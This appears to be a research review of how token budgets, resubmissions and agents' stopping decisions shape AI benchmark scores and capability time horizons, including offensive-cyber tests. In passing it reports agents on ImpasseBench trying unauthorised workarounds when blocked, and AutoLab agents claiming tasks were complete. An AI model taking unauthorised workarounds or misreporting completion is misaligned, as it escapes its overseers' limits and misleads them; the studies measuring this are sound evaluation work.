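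A larger budget can raise a model's score without adding a new skill. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), a test of breaking encryption methods, gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 first two hours and then sixteen hours per task. The longer limit turned 57 failures into successes. In about 49 of these, the model had already found the weakness in the two-hour run and lacked only the time to finish a search or write a working program. On one task, it had worked out the whole attack but never wrote the code, which takes seconds to run. The two-hour score fairly measures what the model delivers in two hours, but it understates the model's skill.

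How much a larger budget helps also depends on the type of work. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 55.6 percent on the hacking benchmark Cybench with a limit of $0.80 per task and 74.4 percent when it could spend more. On a test of defensive work, the same change raised its score only from 91.3 to 93.9 percent, partly because the score was already close to the maximum.

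A model that fails a task after running out of tokens may not succeed with more. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that one model reached its token limit on about 81 percent of the Cybench tasks it failed. Much larger budgets barely improved its success rate, so it was probably using the tokens without making progress.

The budget can also change which system ranks first. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Stateless Language Agents*, compared their system for automated research with three others on four very long programming tasks. Their system scored lower than the best competitor on every task with 175 million tokens, but higher on all four with 700 million. Each system had only one run per task, so chance may have affected individual results.

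### Repeated submissions

A large budget helps partly because the model can submit another answer. The table shows how much the share of solved tasks rose between the first submission and the end of the run, and how many submissions it took to reach 90 percent of that rise.

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback (points) | Gain with feedback (points) | Submissions for 90% of the gain, without feedback | Submissions for 90% of the gain, with feedback |
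|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 12 | 13 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 3 | 3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 4 | 3 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 14 | 5 |

HealthBench scores rose with resubmission but barely rose with a larger token budget. Its answers are short, so the few submissions that help probably fit within the usual limit.

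Feedback had a statistically clear effect on eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. The feedback gave no hint of what was wrong. On these two benchmarks, successful runs with feedback took slightly more submissions than successful runs without it. Feedback seems to have helped by keeping models searching when they would otherwise have settled on a wrong answer.

Unlimited tries with feedback can also reward guessing. A model could solve any multiple-choice question by submitting each option in turn, so McFadyen and colleagues removed such questions from Humanity's Last Exam. They consider it most realistic to tell a model whether its answer is correct where a checker already exists, as in programming or formal proof, and less realistic for open-ended expert questions.

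Most runs without feedback ended because the model kept repeating itself. This happened in 92 to 100 percent of runs on four of the benchmarks and 66 percent on TerminalBench, where the rest ran out of tokens. Raising the cap can't improve a run that ended this way. Some of the flat curves may therefore reflect this stopping rule, or agents' tendency to leave budget unused, rather than a limit on what more work could achieve.

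The scores without feedback are also more generous than they look, because a run counts as a success if any of its submissions is correct, even if the model later replaced that submission with a wrong one. Like pass@k, this assumes that someone can pick out the correct answer. Counting only the first submission would remove the whole gain of 5 to 13 points in the second column of the table.

Counting only the last submission also lowered the scores on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro did not change, because models that reached a correct repair kept it. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks. A user who receives one final answer should therefore expect a result between the first-submission score and the published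 one.

### One long run or several short ones

An evaluator can use the same budget for one long run, which researchers call serial use, or divide it among several independent runs, which they call parallel use. A long run can build on its earlier work and correct mistakes, while a fresh run can avoid an earlier run's bad idea. Parallel use works only if each share of the budget is large enough. Suppose a run of 2 million tokens succeeds with probability 0.3, and any shorter run fails. A budget of 10 million tokens allows five 2-million-token runs, and at least one succeeds 83 percent of the time. If the same budget were split into ten runs of 1 million tokens, all would fail.

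McFadyen and colleagues compared one run that could use the whole budget with ten runs that could each use a tenth of it. The score for the ten runs is a pass@10, but those runs split one budget, whereas in ordinary pass@10 each run has a full budget.

| Benchmark | Solved by one long run (%) | Solved by at least one of ten short runs (%) | Total budget at which ten runs overtake one (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
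| HealthBench | 50.1 | 78.4 | 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7 | 60.6 | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7 | 72.0 | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5 | 65.3 | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3 | 70.1 | 23–30 million |

Parallel runs helped most on the two benchmarks where the model answers a question without using tools. On the other three, the model works with files and programs, and each new run has to repeat the early steps. Short runs on these benchmarks overtook a long one only near the top of the tested range. The newest models gained least from dividing the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did better with one long run.

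Part of the advantage of ten runs over one on the question-answering benchmarks may come from using more of the budget. A single run on Humanity's Last Exam usually ended in repetition long before it reached 5 million tokens. Each of the ten runs can continue until it repeats itself, so together they may use several times as many tokens.

Errors in grading may also have inflated the HealthBench figure. McFadyen and colleagues compared the language model that graded the answers with two stronger ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, the grader accepted only 1 of 2,186 wrong answers, too few to explain the gain. On HealthBench, the differences between its scores and those of the stronger models had a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out because they are about equally likely in both directions.

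Grading errors cancel in an average, but a single false pass adds a success in pass@10. Suppose that every answer to a question should score 0.25, the pass mark is 0.38 as in the study, and the errors are independent. One answer would pass 29 percent of the time, but at least one of ten would pass 97 percent of the time. In practice, the errors tended to fall on the same questions, which reduces the inflation. The 28-point gain on HealthBench is still less certain than the 19-point gain on Humanity's Last Exam.

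Long runs may become less efficient as they continue. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Liu and colleagues with coding sessions of up to 100 million tokens. The agents at first improved faster than independent sampling would have, but later fell behind it, so several shorter sessions could beat one long one. A score at one budget doesn't show whether the evaluator divided that budget well.

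### Time horizons under different caps

Policymakers often track AI progress through time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a set success rate, where length means the time a skilled person needs. In the usual method, explained in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, evaluators time human experts on each task, fit a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time, and find where the curve crosses 50 or 80 percent. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult the tasks are, and the model may finish them in much less than two hours.

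The horizon depends strongly on the token cap. On AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, the estimated 80 percent horizon of the most advanced models was about 2 hours with a cap of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. A study by the company Lyptus Research found a similar effect on the 50 percent horizon. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its budget increased from 2 to 10 million tokens.

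The token cap also affects how fast models appear to improve. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend was about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that horizons were doubling every 4.7 months under the lower cap. If that trend were 60 percent steeper, they would double about every 2.9 months.

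A low fixed cap on tokens cuts off attempts at the longest tasks first, while still allowing full attempts at short ones, because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI compared human working time with the fewest tokens any agent needed to succeed, using 78 of its own tasks and 211 of METR's. An agent typically needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week of work.

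As a simplified example, suppose an agent needs a million tokens for each hour a task would take a human. An older model can complete 5-hour tasks and a newer one 20-hour tasks. Under a cap of 2.5 million tokens, both stop at 2.5 hours and look equally capable. Under a cap of 50 million, their horizons are 5 and 20 hours. The low cap understates the abilities of both models, but it understates the newer one's more.

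Real tasks don't follow such a strict rule. GPT-5.5 completed five of AISI's six longest tasks on every attempt with only 2.5 million tokens, although experts need at least eight hours for each. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* found only a weak rank correlation (0.32) between experts' difficulty ratings and agents' token use on coding tasks. About 7 percent of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. But few of the study's tasks would take a person more than four hours, and a relationship that is clear across tasks lasting from minutes to days can be hard to see over a narrower range.

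The cap does affect results on very long tasks. UK AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. An earlier AISI study of this test and a second simulated network found that increasing the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off.

The 14-hour figure is uncertain because it exceeds the longest task in AISI's set, which takes 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. AISI reported in May 2026 that without the 2.5-million-token cap, success rates were so high that it could not calculate horizons. It kept the cap so that it could compare models, but acknowledged that the results were too low. METR also warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

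The choice of curve also affects the estimates. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that most reasonable alternatives lower recent 50 percent estimates and often raise those at 80 percent. The evidence that a higher cap lengthens the horizon is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any exact number of hours.

### What a rising curve shows

If a score is still rising when the evaluator stops, a larger budget would probably have produced more successes, so the score is a lower bound on what the system can reach. A flat curve is harder to interpret, because the model may have reached its limit or the software may have held it back. In an example from *Beyond Success Rate*, DeepSeek v4 Pro seemed to gain almost nothing from a larger budget, but its original runs had such a low limit that they contained almost no high-budget work to examine.

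Even when the success rate rises with the token budget, the next gain may not be worth paying for. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. About 8 percent of the tasks required budgets between 10 and 50 million tokens. The average run under the 50-million-token limit cost about $10, which is affordable for one attempt, but each further doubling adds about twice as many tokens as the one before for the same gain.

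In an illustration from AISI, a model succeeds in 5 percent of runs with a budget of 2 million tokens and 30 percent with 50 million. Each doubling of the budget then adds about 5.4 percentage points. If a million tokens cost 20 cents and unsuccessful runs use their whole budget, going from 2 to 4 million tokens costs about $7 per extra success, and going from 50 to 100 million costs about $130. A user who values a success at $50 and considers one doubling at a time would stop at about 32 million tokens, with a success rate of 27 percent. If the pattern continued, the model would reach 35 percent with 100 million.

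## How AI agents decide to stop, compared with a cost-optimal searcher

A user can set a spending limit in advance, but the agent still has to decide when to stop within it. A cost-optimal searcher continues only while the expected gain from more work exceeds its cost. Researchers can't observe what an agent expects, but they can test whether it stops earlier or later when the likely gain, the price or the evidence changes.

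According to the theory, stopping should depend on how much further work is likely to add, and the effort already spent should not matter in itself. Earlier results matter only if they help predict the next one.

An agent should also accept a worse result when each attempt costs more. A limit that it would not have reached anyway should not change when it stops.

Finally, an agent should stop sooner if it finds evidence that it can't succeed. Such evidence can be much stronger than an ordinary failure. Suppose 5 percent of tasks are impossible and each attempt at a possible task succeeds half the time. If a certain error message appears on 90 percent of impossible tasks and 1 percent of possible ones, seeing it raises the probability that the task is impossible from 5 to 83 percent. It would take six or seven ordinary failures to raise the probability that much.

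### Do agents stop when there is little left to gain?

In most of the AutoLab runs described earlier, the agent chose to stop well before the deadline. To find out what prompts these stops, Zheng and colleagues compared runs of the same model on the same task at the same point in the budget, so neither ability nor difficulty could explain the differences.

Agents tended to stop just after submitting work. A run's current score did not predict whether the agent would stop. The time since the run's last improvement did not predict it either, after controlling for the time since the last submission. In 86.7 percent of cases, the agent claimed in its final message that the task was complete, and only 3.4 percent of these messages mentioned time.

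Any sensible agent submits its work before it quits, so stopping after a submission is not a mistake in itself. An agent that learns from failure might also stop after a disappointing submission. The last submission in a run was a new best only 26 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for earlier submissions in the same runs. The stronger evidence against cost-optimal stopping is that the score made no difference to whether agents stopped, even though it was a good guide to what more work would bring.

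Zheng and colleagues define headroom as the gap between a run's best score and the level other runs reach on the same task. On AutoLab, a run 10 points behind comparable runs gained 2.4 points more than they did over the next 10 percent of the budget, when the average gain was 6.6 points. A long spell without improvement made a new best less likely in the next step, although on AutoLab this effect was small and uncertain. Such a spell had no detectable effect on the size of the next improvement. In one example, two GLM runs had each gone about 10 percent of the budget without improving. The run with 65 points went on to gain another 22.7, and the run with 91 points gained 1.0.

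These findings suggest that an agent should continue as long as πμ is greater than the cost of the next step, where π is the probability that the step brings an improvement and μ is the average number of points an improvement adds. Zheng and colleagues applied a version of this rule to recorded runs, using other models' results to estimate the expected gain and starting a fresh run whenever an agent quit. The rule used half the time budget on average and scored 5.9 points more on AutoLab and 5.4 more on FrontierSWE than the best of several simpler rules.

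The rule helped DeepSeek V4 Pro most on AutoLab, by 14.2 points, because this model often kept working long after its progress had slowed. The models that usually quit early gained at most 1.7 points from the rule, and gained more from fresh starts alone. AutoLab runs therefore show both premature stopping and over-persistence, which means continuing after the evidence shows that further effort is not worthwhile. No agent could have followed the rule exactly, because it uses other models' scores, which the agents could not see.

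AutoLab doesn't penalize agents for using time within the budget, so an agent trying only to maximize its score should work until the deadline. Quitting early could still be right if saving time has value that the benchmark doesn't count. Similar runs that continued gained 4.8 points on average, so quitting was the better choice only if the time saved was worth more than those points.

Shopping agents also stop too soon. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested agents in online stores that try to steer their purchases. In a review of 200 runs, agents often bought a product that met the basic requirements after comparing only a few visible options. They frequently stated that they had searched enough, whether or not they had found the best product. Accepting an early option is reasonable if the first results are a fair sample, but a store that controls the order can list its preferred products first and better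 ones further down.

### Work that continues after the tests pass

Coding agents often do the opposite and keep working after they have a good solution. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied about 6,000 runs by eight open models on SWE-bench Verified. They replayed the commands in each run, recovered the patch after each command, and scored it with tests the agent never saw. This shows when a patch first became correct, whether later changes broke it, and what the remaining work cost.

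Qwen3.6-27B issued 18 more commands on average after its own tests first passed. This extra work made up 42 percent of the cost of those runs with mini-SWE-agent, a simple agent program, and 66 percent with the larger SWE-agent. In 80 to 87 percent of cases with mini-SWE-agent, the model submitted the same patch it had when the tests first passed.

Much of this work could still have been worth doing, because a passing test doesn't prove that a patch is correct. mini-SWE-agent's instructions also tell the model to test unusual cases before finishing. Yang and colleagues calculated the most that an agent with perfect hindsight could save by stopping at one of its passing tests without losing quality. For Qwen3.6-27B, this was 25 percent of the cost with mini-SWE-agent and 57 percent with SWE-agent. For some models it was below 1 percent.

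A practical rule, which stopped a run once the agent's tests had passed twice on the same patch, achieved much of the possible saving. In a repeat trial on 386 new runs, the rule cut costs by 23 percent and lowered the share of tasks solved by one percentage point, though the true drop could be more than two points.

Whether this is a good trade depends on the value of a success. If an average run costs C and a solved task is worth V, the rule saves 0.23C and loses 0.01V, so it is worthwhile only if V is less than 23 times C. A first attempt cost 42 cents in the OpenHands runs that Huang analysed, and at that price the rule would be worthwhile only if a repair were worth less than about $10. Many companies would pay more than that to fix a bug, so continuing after the tests pass may be the better choice even when most of the extra work changes nothing.

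The risk also depends on what an agent does with the extra time. For a rule that submits the current patch when it stops a run, the loss in solved tasks is

r × u × δ,

where r is the share of runs that the rule stops, u is the share of those in which the agent would have changed its patch later, and δ is the net share of the changes that turn a wrong patch into a correct one. Qwen3.6-27B later changed its patch in 40 percent of stopped runs with SWE-agent and 10 percent with mini-SWE-agent. Stopping early therefore cost 2.8 points with SWE-agent and only 0.3 with mini-SWE-agent. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later changes broke more patches than they repaired, so δ was negative and stopping early raised the success rate.

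Prompting the agents to stop sooner did not work, but Yang and colleagues had more success with training. They cut an agent's own runs at the point where its tests had passed twice and trained it to submit there. On new tasks, the trained agent cost 30 percent less, and its success rate was 1.2 percentage points lower.

### Do agents respond to price?

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave agents a search tool that sometimes failed and returned an unrelated paragraph. The agents had to answer questions that required facts from two paragraphs, with at most eight actions each. The tool failed permanently on some questions and recovered after one, two or three failures on others, so giving up at the first useless result was not always right.

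After each result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy whether the result was useful, so the question couldn't affect the agent's run. Every model whose judgments they recorded rated 97 to 100 percent of a failing tool's results as useless. But after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered on at most 7 percent of questions. On the rest, they usually kept searching until they ran out of actions.

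The agents could often have answered from memory. Claude Haiku 4.5 got five useless results in a row on 284 questions. It answered only one of those questions on its own, but got 114 right when the software made it answer at that point.

The original instructions did not mention the eight-action limit or say that an unanswered question counted as a failure, so continuing to search could have been reasonable. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested prompts that added this information, a stopping rule or a price per search. They also tested software that enforced the stopping rule by blocking every action except answering after five useless results in a row.

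They tested whether agents stopped in response to the evidence by comparing decisions made at the same step. The table shows how much more likely an agent was to stop and answer when it had judged every result useless than when it had judged the latest useless but an earlier one useful. A positive number means that a longer run of useless results made the agent more likely to stop.

| Model | Original prompt (points) | Limit stated (points) | Rule stated (points) | Limit and price stated (points) | Rule enforced (points) |
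|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −11 | −18 | −31 | −18 | +33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −2 | −10 | +9 | −17 | +37 |
| Qwen3-8B | −6 | −20 | −18 | −19 | +33 |
| Qwen3-32B | −7 | 0 | +8 | +9 | +33 |

A negative number does not necessarily indicate a mistake, because an agent that has found something useful has good reason to answer. When Zhang and colleagues separated the effect of useful results from that of useless ones, each further useless result still lowered the three smaller models' chance of answering by one or two percentage points under the original prompt.

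Stating the limit made the three smaller models answer, but mostly on the last action. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the limit, these models answered on the sixteenth action instead of the eighth and were no more accurate. Waiting does no harm if searches are free, but it is wasteful if each search costs 0.05 and a correct answer is worth 1, because another search then has to raise the chance of a correct answer by at least five percentage points to be worthwhile.

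When the prompt stated this cost, the smaller models still waited for the last action. Qwen3-32B began to base its decision to stop partly on the evidence. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered almost every question regardless of the evidence, which raised its success rate. Stating the cost therefore changed how some models behaved, but it did not make them weigh the value of the next search against its cost.

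Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model whose stopping partly followed the evidence without help, but it still used up its actions on 45 percent of the questions where the enforced rule would have made it answer. A reasoning mode, which lets a model work through a problem before it acts, made Qwen3-32B stop too early. On questions where the tool recovered after two failures, the model gave up before seeing a genuine result 47 percent of the time.

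### Can agents forecast what they will spend?

To respond sensibly to price, an agent also has to know roughly how much work remains. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether five models could estimate this on box-pushing puzzles, question answering, software repairs and a warehouse simulation. They recorded complete runs without a budget, then showed each model its own runs up to successive points and asked it to predict a range for the remaining cost or declare success impossible. Using recorded runs kept the cost of forecasting out of the cost being predicted.

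In all four settings, every model underestimated the remaining cost more often than it overestimated it. On runs that would eventually fail, the models predicted success more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of the budget. They usually predicted failure only in the last fifth of the budget. Under McCall's theory, searchers this optimistic continue for too long even if they follow the right stopping rule.

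The forecasts were useful despite these errors. Stopping a run when the model declared success impossible saved 28 to 64 percent of the tokens spent on failed runs. It also lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because some of the stopped runs would have succeeded.

If half of all runs fail and failed runs cost as much as successful ones, the rule saves 14 to 32 percent of total spending. It is worth using only when the value of a success is below a threshold, which ranges from 3 to 20 times the cost of an average run depending on how savings and losses combine. For more valuable tasks, the forecasts would have to be more accurate to be worth acting on.

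Agents' success rates correlated only weakly, at about 0.35, with how accurately they predicted success or failure. On the question-answering tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 solved the most questions, at 75.8 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 forecast costs better. The true cost fell within Sonnet's predicted range 36.5 percent of the time, compared with 23.1 percent for Opus. Lin and colleagues had to ask for these forecasts, and the results of Zhang, Wan and colleagues suggest that an agent may not act on a correct forecast on its own.

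### Do agents act on evidence that they can't succeed?

*Knowing When to Stop: The Evidence-Action Gap in Coding Agents*, by Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), introduces ImpasseBench, a benchmark that makes solvable software repairs impossible in controlled ways. For example, the agent may lack permission to change the file it has to repair. Other faults only prevent testing, and some disappear on a retry, so an agent that gives up at every error also does badly.

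The benchmark has 102 repair tasks, twelve kinds of fault and a limit of 80 steps. For each lasting fault, the researchers specified in advance what an agent has to see before it can know what is wrong. For instance, an agent that can't write to a file must also have found that it doesn't own the file, or have tried and failed to change the permissions. Software then identified the step at which each run had gathered this evidence.

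In runs that needed outside help, the agents gathered sufficient evidence 98.6 percent of the time, after seven or eight steps on average. After gathering it, they made another 38.9 tool calls on average. Only 20.3 percent stopped within ten steps, and 33.5 percent of the runs continued until they reached the limit.

Agents could already end a run by reporting that they couldn't verify their work. Chen, Zhao and colleagues added a tool for asking a person for help and told agents to use it for lasting problems they couldn't fix. In matched comparisons, the share of runs that reached the limit fell from 34.0 to 6.7 percent, and the average number of calls after the evidence was complete fell from 38.9 to 17.5.

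| Model | Runs in which the agent asked for help (%) | Change in calls after the evidence was complete | Change in runs that reached the limit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7 | −8.9 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.7 | −42.4 | −40.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.8 | −6.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 82.0 | −30.4 | −36.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 82.0 | −45.0 | −73.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.9 | −30.4 | −64.6 |
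| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 49.4 | −4.2 | −0.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 19.7 | −0.9 | −0.6 |

The GPT-5.6 and Qwen models changed little because they rarely or never reached the limit even without the tool. The large effect on the other models suggests that they could stop but did not treat stopping as an acceptable result. The experiment can't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of its accompanying instructions.

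The tool also led agents to stop too early in some runs. In ten runs, agents asked for help without repairing anything, although the fault would have cleared after two failed calls. Nine of these runs were by GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on tasks with recoverable faults fell from 70.1 to 63.7 percent.

Reminders can help a model that doesn't use the tool. In one experiment, software watched for the telling combination of errors and then prompted Qwen3-Coder 30B to review what it could still do. On a separate set of tasks with lasting faults, the share of runs in which the model asked for help rose from 16.3 to 42.5 percent. The agent could continue when a request led to the fault being removed, and the share of tasks it eventually solved rose from 7.6 to 21.8 percent.

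### Tasks with a known best policy

In all these studies, the best time to stop depends on probabilities that nobody knows exactly. A few researchers have given models artificial tasks where the best time to stop can be calculated. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) used a version of Pandora's problem with three boxes, one of which contains a prize. The agent can guess a box at once or check boxes first, but each check multiplies the value of the prize by a known factor between 0 and 1. The paper tested the small model Qwen3-8B on 100 such problems.

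| Information and mode | Choices that matched the reference policy (%) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| No probabilities, no reasoning | 11 | 0.441 |
| No probabilities, with reasoning | 23 | 0.476 |
| Probabilities given, no reasoning | 20 | 0.436 |
| Probabilities given, with reasoning | 94 | 0.625 |
| Reference policy | 100 | 0.649 |

Even a small model made nearly all the right choices when it was given the probabilities and time to reason. The low scores when probabilities weren't provided are less informative, because no searcher can follow a policy that depends on numbers it doesn't have.

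The reference policy is not quite optimal. It guesses only when the most likely box has a probability above the factor for a check. If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the factor is 0.6, it checks a box first and earns 0.48 on average, while guessing at once earns 0.50. The match rate therefore measures agreement with a good but imperfect rule, so the average reward is the better guide to performance.

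The same model did worse in more realistic settings. In one, it had to decide whether to look up the answer to each question, and the cost of doing so varied. Without reasoning, it looked up 97.7 percent of the answers whatever the cost. With reasoning, it looked up 61.4 percent, and the cost affected its decisions only slightly. It did slightly better when Ding and colleagues told it how likely it was to know the answer already.

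In the other setting, the model could test its assumptions about a data file before running its program. It always tested first, even when running the program would have revealed the answer at a lower cost. This habit persisted after training with a reward that included the costs of testing and running, but changed when the model was given estimates of the likely file format. This suggests that the model mainly lacked usable probabilities.

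*The Art of Knowing When to Stop* (Zhang and Zhao, 2024) uses a ten-step game. At each step, a player either collects points from the best item so far or tries to create a better one, giving up the points they could have collected at that step. The best policy is to create items until a certain step and collect points from then on. The table shows the step at which two older models most often switched from creating to collecting.

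| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Increase in value after a success | Best step to switch | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 times | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| 80% | 1.5 times | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| 20% | 3 times | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| 20% | 1.5 times | 0 | 5 | 3 |

GPT-4 Turbo switched at about the same time in every version of the game, so it stopped too early when creating items was profitable and too late when it wasn't. The models did much better when the prompt gave them the formula for the best policy and asked them to explain an example. These models are from 2024, so the result doesn't show how current ones would play.

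*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports a bargaining experiment that tested something close to a reservation value. A player who rejects an offer receives a fixed number of points instead, so the lowest acceptable offer should equal that number. Only one of twelve models used that number as its threshold. Another accepted 10 points instead of a guaranteed 40 in all 540 of its games.

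People do better in some experiments of this kind, though they also make systematic errors. Brown, Flinn and Schotter (2009), in *Real-Time Search in the Laboratory and the Market*, asked students before each offer to state the lowest wage they would accept. Their first answers averaged 102 percent of the best value. The threshold then fell sharply as they searched, although the best value stayed the same, and most of the decline seems to have come from the discomfort of waiting. Goldstein, McAfee and colleagues found that people learned to stop at nearly the right time when they searched repeatedly from the same distributions. In an experiment by Marcu and Noussair (2022), optimal search theory predicted behaviour well, and adding regret or attention to past costs did not improve the predictions. McGee (2023), in *Gender Differences in Reservation Wages in Search Experiments*, found that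 women set their thresholds too low for their own risk tolerance early in the search, while men did not.

### Which departures could be rational

An agent that looks irrational may be pursuing a different goal from the one the researcher assumes. If training rewards only completed tasks and doesn't penalize extra steps, an agent gets no reward for stopping early but might still succeed if it continues, so it should use its whole budget, however poor its chances. Chen, Zhao and colleagues attribute over-persistence to this kind of training, but they did not vary the training to test this.

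Continuing can also be worthwhile at ordinary prices. If a tool call costs one cent and a repair is worth $50, the 39 extra calls in an average ImpasseBench run cost 39 cents. They are worth making if their chance of producing a repair is above 0.8 percent, and an agent that has just failed to change a file might reasonably estimate a higher chance than that. This calculation leaves out the harm from unauthorised workarounds that some agents tried.

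Stopping early may make sense in a conversation, because a user who receives an imperfect result can ask for more work. The agent loses little and may save the user time. AutoLab includes no follow-up requests, so an agent with the same habit lowers its score there.

Unknown time limits are a weaker explanation for why models search so little. In an earlier economic benchmark, *EconEvals* (2025), some models tried few options even when the prompt told them how many periods remained and that only their best action would count.

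It is also hard to explain opposite errors by the same model with hidden costs. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually quit its AutoLab runs early, although similar runs suggest that more work would have raised its score. On ImpasseBench without the help tool, it kept working to the limit in at least 40 percent of the runs that needed outside help. A cost high enough to justify quitting on AutoLab should have made it stop much sooner on ImpasseBench, unless it valued a repair far more than a higher score.

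An agent would make both errors if it followed a simpler rule of continuing until it had work that looked finished enough to hand in, and then stopping. This rule fits the many AutoLab runs that ended with a claim of completion, the shopping agents that bought the first acceptable product, and the agents that kept searching with a broken tool. It doesn't fit the Qwen3-Coder models, which usually ended their ImpasseBench runs without reaching the limit, even though they had not finished the repair.

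### Measuring the distance from the best policy

Most of these studies show that agents depart from cost-optimal stopping but don't measure how much the agents lose by it. To calculate the best policy, a researcher needs the value of a success, the cost of more work and the probabilities that a well-informed searcher would use. Benchmarks rarely state the value or the cost. The probabilities are even harder to obtain, because each run changes the situation the agent faces next. Kalayci and colleagues point out that no stopping rule can guarantee a bounded loss if the distribution of rewards is unrestricted.

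Researchers therefore compare agents with simple stopping rules or with perfect hindsight. Zhang, Wan and colleagues found that the success rates of agents without help were 6 to 13 percentage points lower than that of the best simple rule, chosen after seeing the results. Comparison with simple rules may miss some of an agent's errors. Yang and colleagues calculated that perfect hindsight could save 73 to 90 percent of the cost of coding runs. About half of that saving came from immediately abandoning runs that never succeeded. No agent could have identified those runs at the start, so comparison with hindsight exaggerates an agent's errors.

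A better experiment could start from the earlier scoring example. *Peer Effects on Real-Time Search Behavior in Experimental Stock Markets* describes the same problem for human participants, with offers spread evenly from 0 to 1,000 and a cost of 20 per offer. The best threshold is 800. A language model could receive the same instructions, state its threshold before each offer, and then accept or reject the offer in a separate step. Any difference between the threshold and the decision would show that the model can state the right rule but doesn't follow it.

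The price has to vary, as the following table shows for an agent that always uses a threshold of 600.

| Cost of an offer | Best threshold | Best average result after costs | Average result with a threshold of 600 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 900 | 900 | 787.5 | 112.5 |
| 20 | 800 | 800 | 750 | 50 |
| 80 | 600 | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| 180 | 400 | 400 | 350 | 50 |

This agent would seem to search perfectly at a cost of 80, even though it ignores the cost. About 100 games at each of the costs 5 and 20 would be enough to detect the loss, because the standard deviation from game to game is only about 120 points. At a cost of 180, the standard deviation is about 370 points, so detecting a loss of 50 points would take more than 400 games.

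The next stage would test learning on pass/fail tasks. The researcher could draw each task's success probability uniformly from 0 to 1 and tell the agent how it was drawn. If a success is worth 9.5 times the cost of an attempt, the agent should quit after eight failures. The researcher could then make a known share of the tasks impossible and add an error message that appears with known frequencies on possible and impossible tasks. The calculation from the earlier example would give the best response to the message.

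A final experiment could use recorded attempts at real tasks. For each task, the researcher would collect and check several hundred attempts by one model. An agent would then pay a stated price to see each attempt and its result, deciding each time whether to buy another. Because all agents would choose from the same attempts, differences in their results would reflect their stopping decisions rather than their skill at the task. The researcher could calculate the best policy for a searcher who knows how success probabilities vary across the tasks but sees only whether each attempt passed or failed. An agent that also learns from reading the failed attempts could do better than this policy.

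## Should capability be read from the best attempt?

Agents often stop at a different point from a cost-optimal searcher, so an evaluator has to decide whether to score what an agent does when left alone or what someone could get from it by insisting on more attempts. The case for counting the best attempt rests on five premises:

1. A system's capability is what a relevant actor, such as a customer or an attacker, could obtain from it.
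2. The actor can try again after a failure.
3. A failed attempt does no harm beyond its cost.
4. The actor recognises a success.
5. The actor would spend up to a known budget.

If all five premises are true, the actor succeeds if at least one attempt within the budget succeeds. The right measure is then pass@k, with k set to the number of attempts the budget allows. Each premise is true for only some uses of AI.

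### Finding an answer once and being dependable

Brooker (2026) argues in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk* that what someone could eventually get from a system is a poor guide to what the system can do. A 20-sided die lands on a given number in 5 percent of rolls, but its pass@100 for that number is 99.4 percent. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, calls the measure "exponentially forgiving" because a fairly small k can make almost anything look good. A person who gets one useful result from ten tries usually concludes that the product is bad.

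The figure of 99.4 percent is correct, but it doesn't show how many rolls a success takes. Someone who rolls until the number comes up, with a limit of 100 rolls, makes about 20 rolls on average. If each roll costs $1, the die is worth using for someone who values a success at $50, but not for someone who values it at $10. An evaluator who published the average number of attempts next to pass@100 would make the die's weakness obvious.

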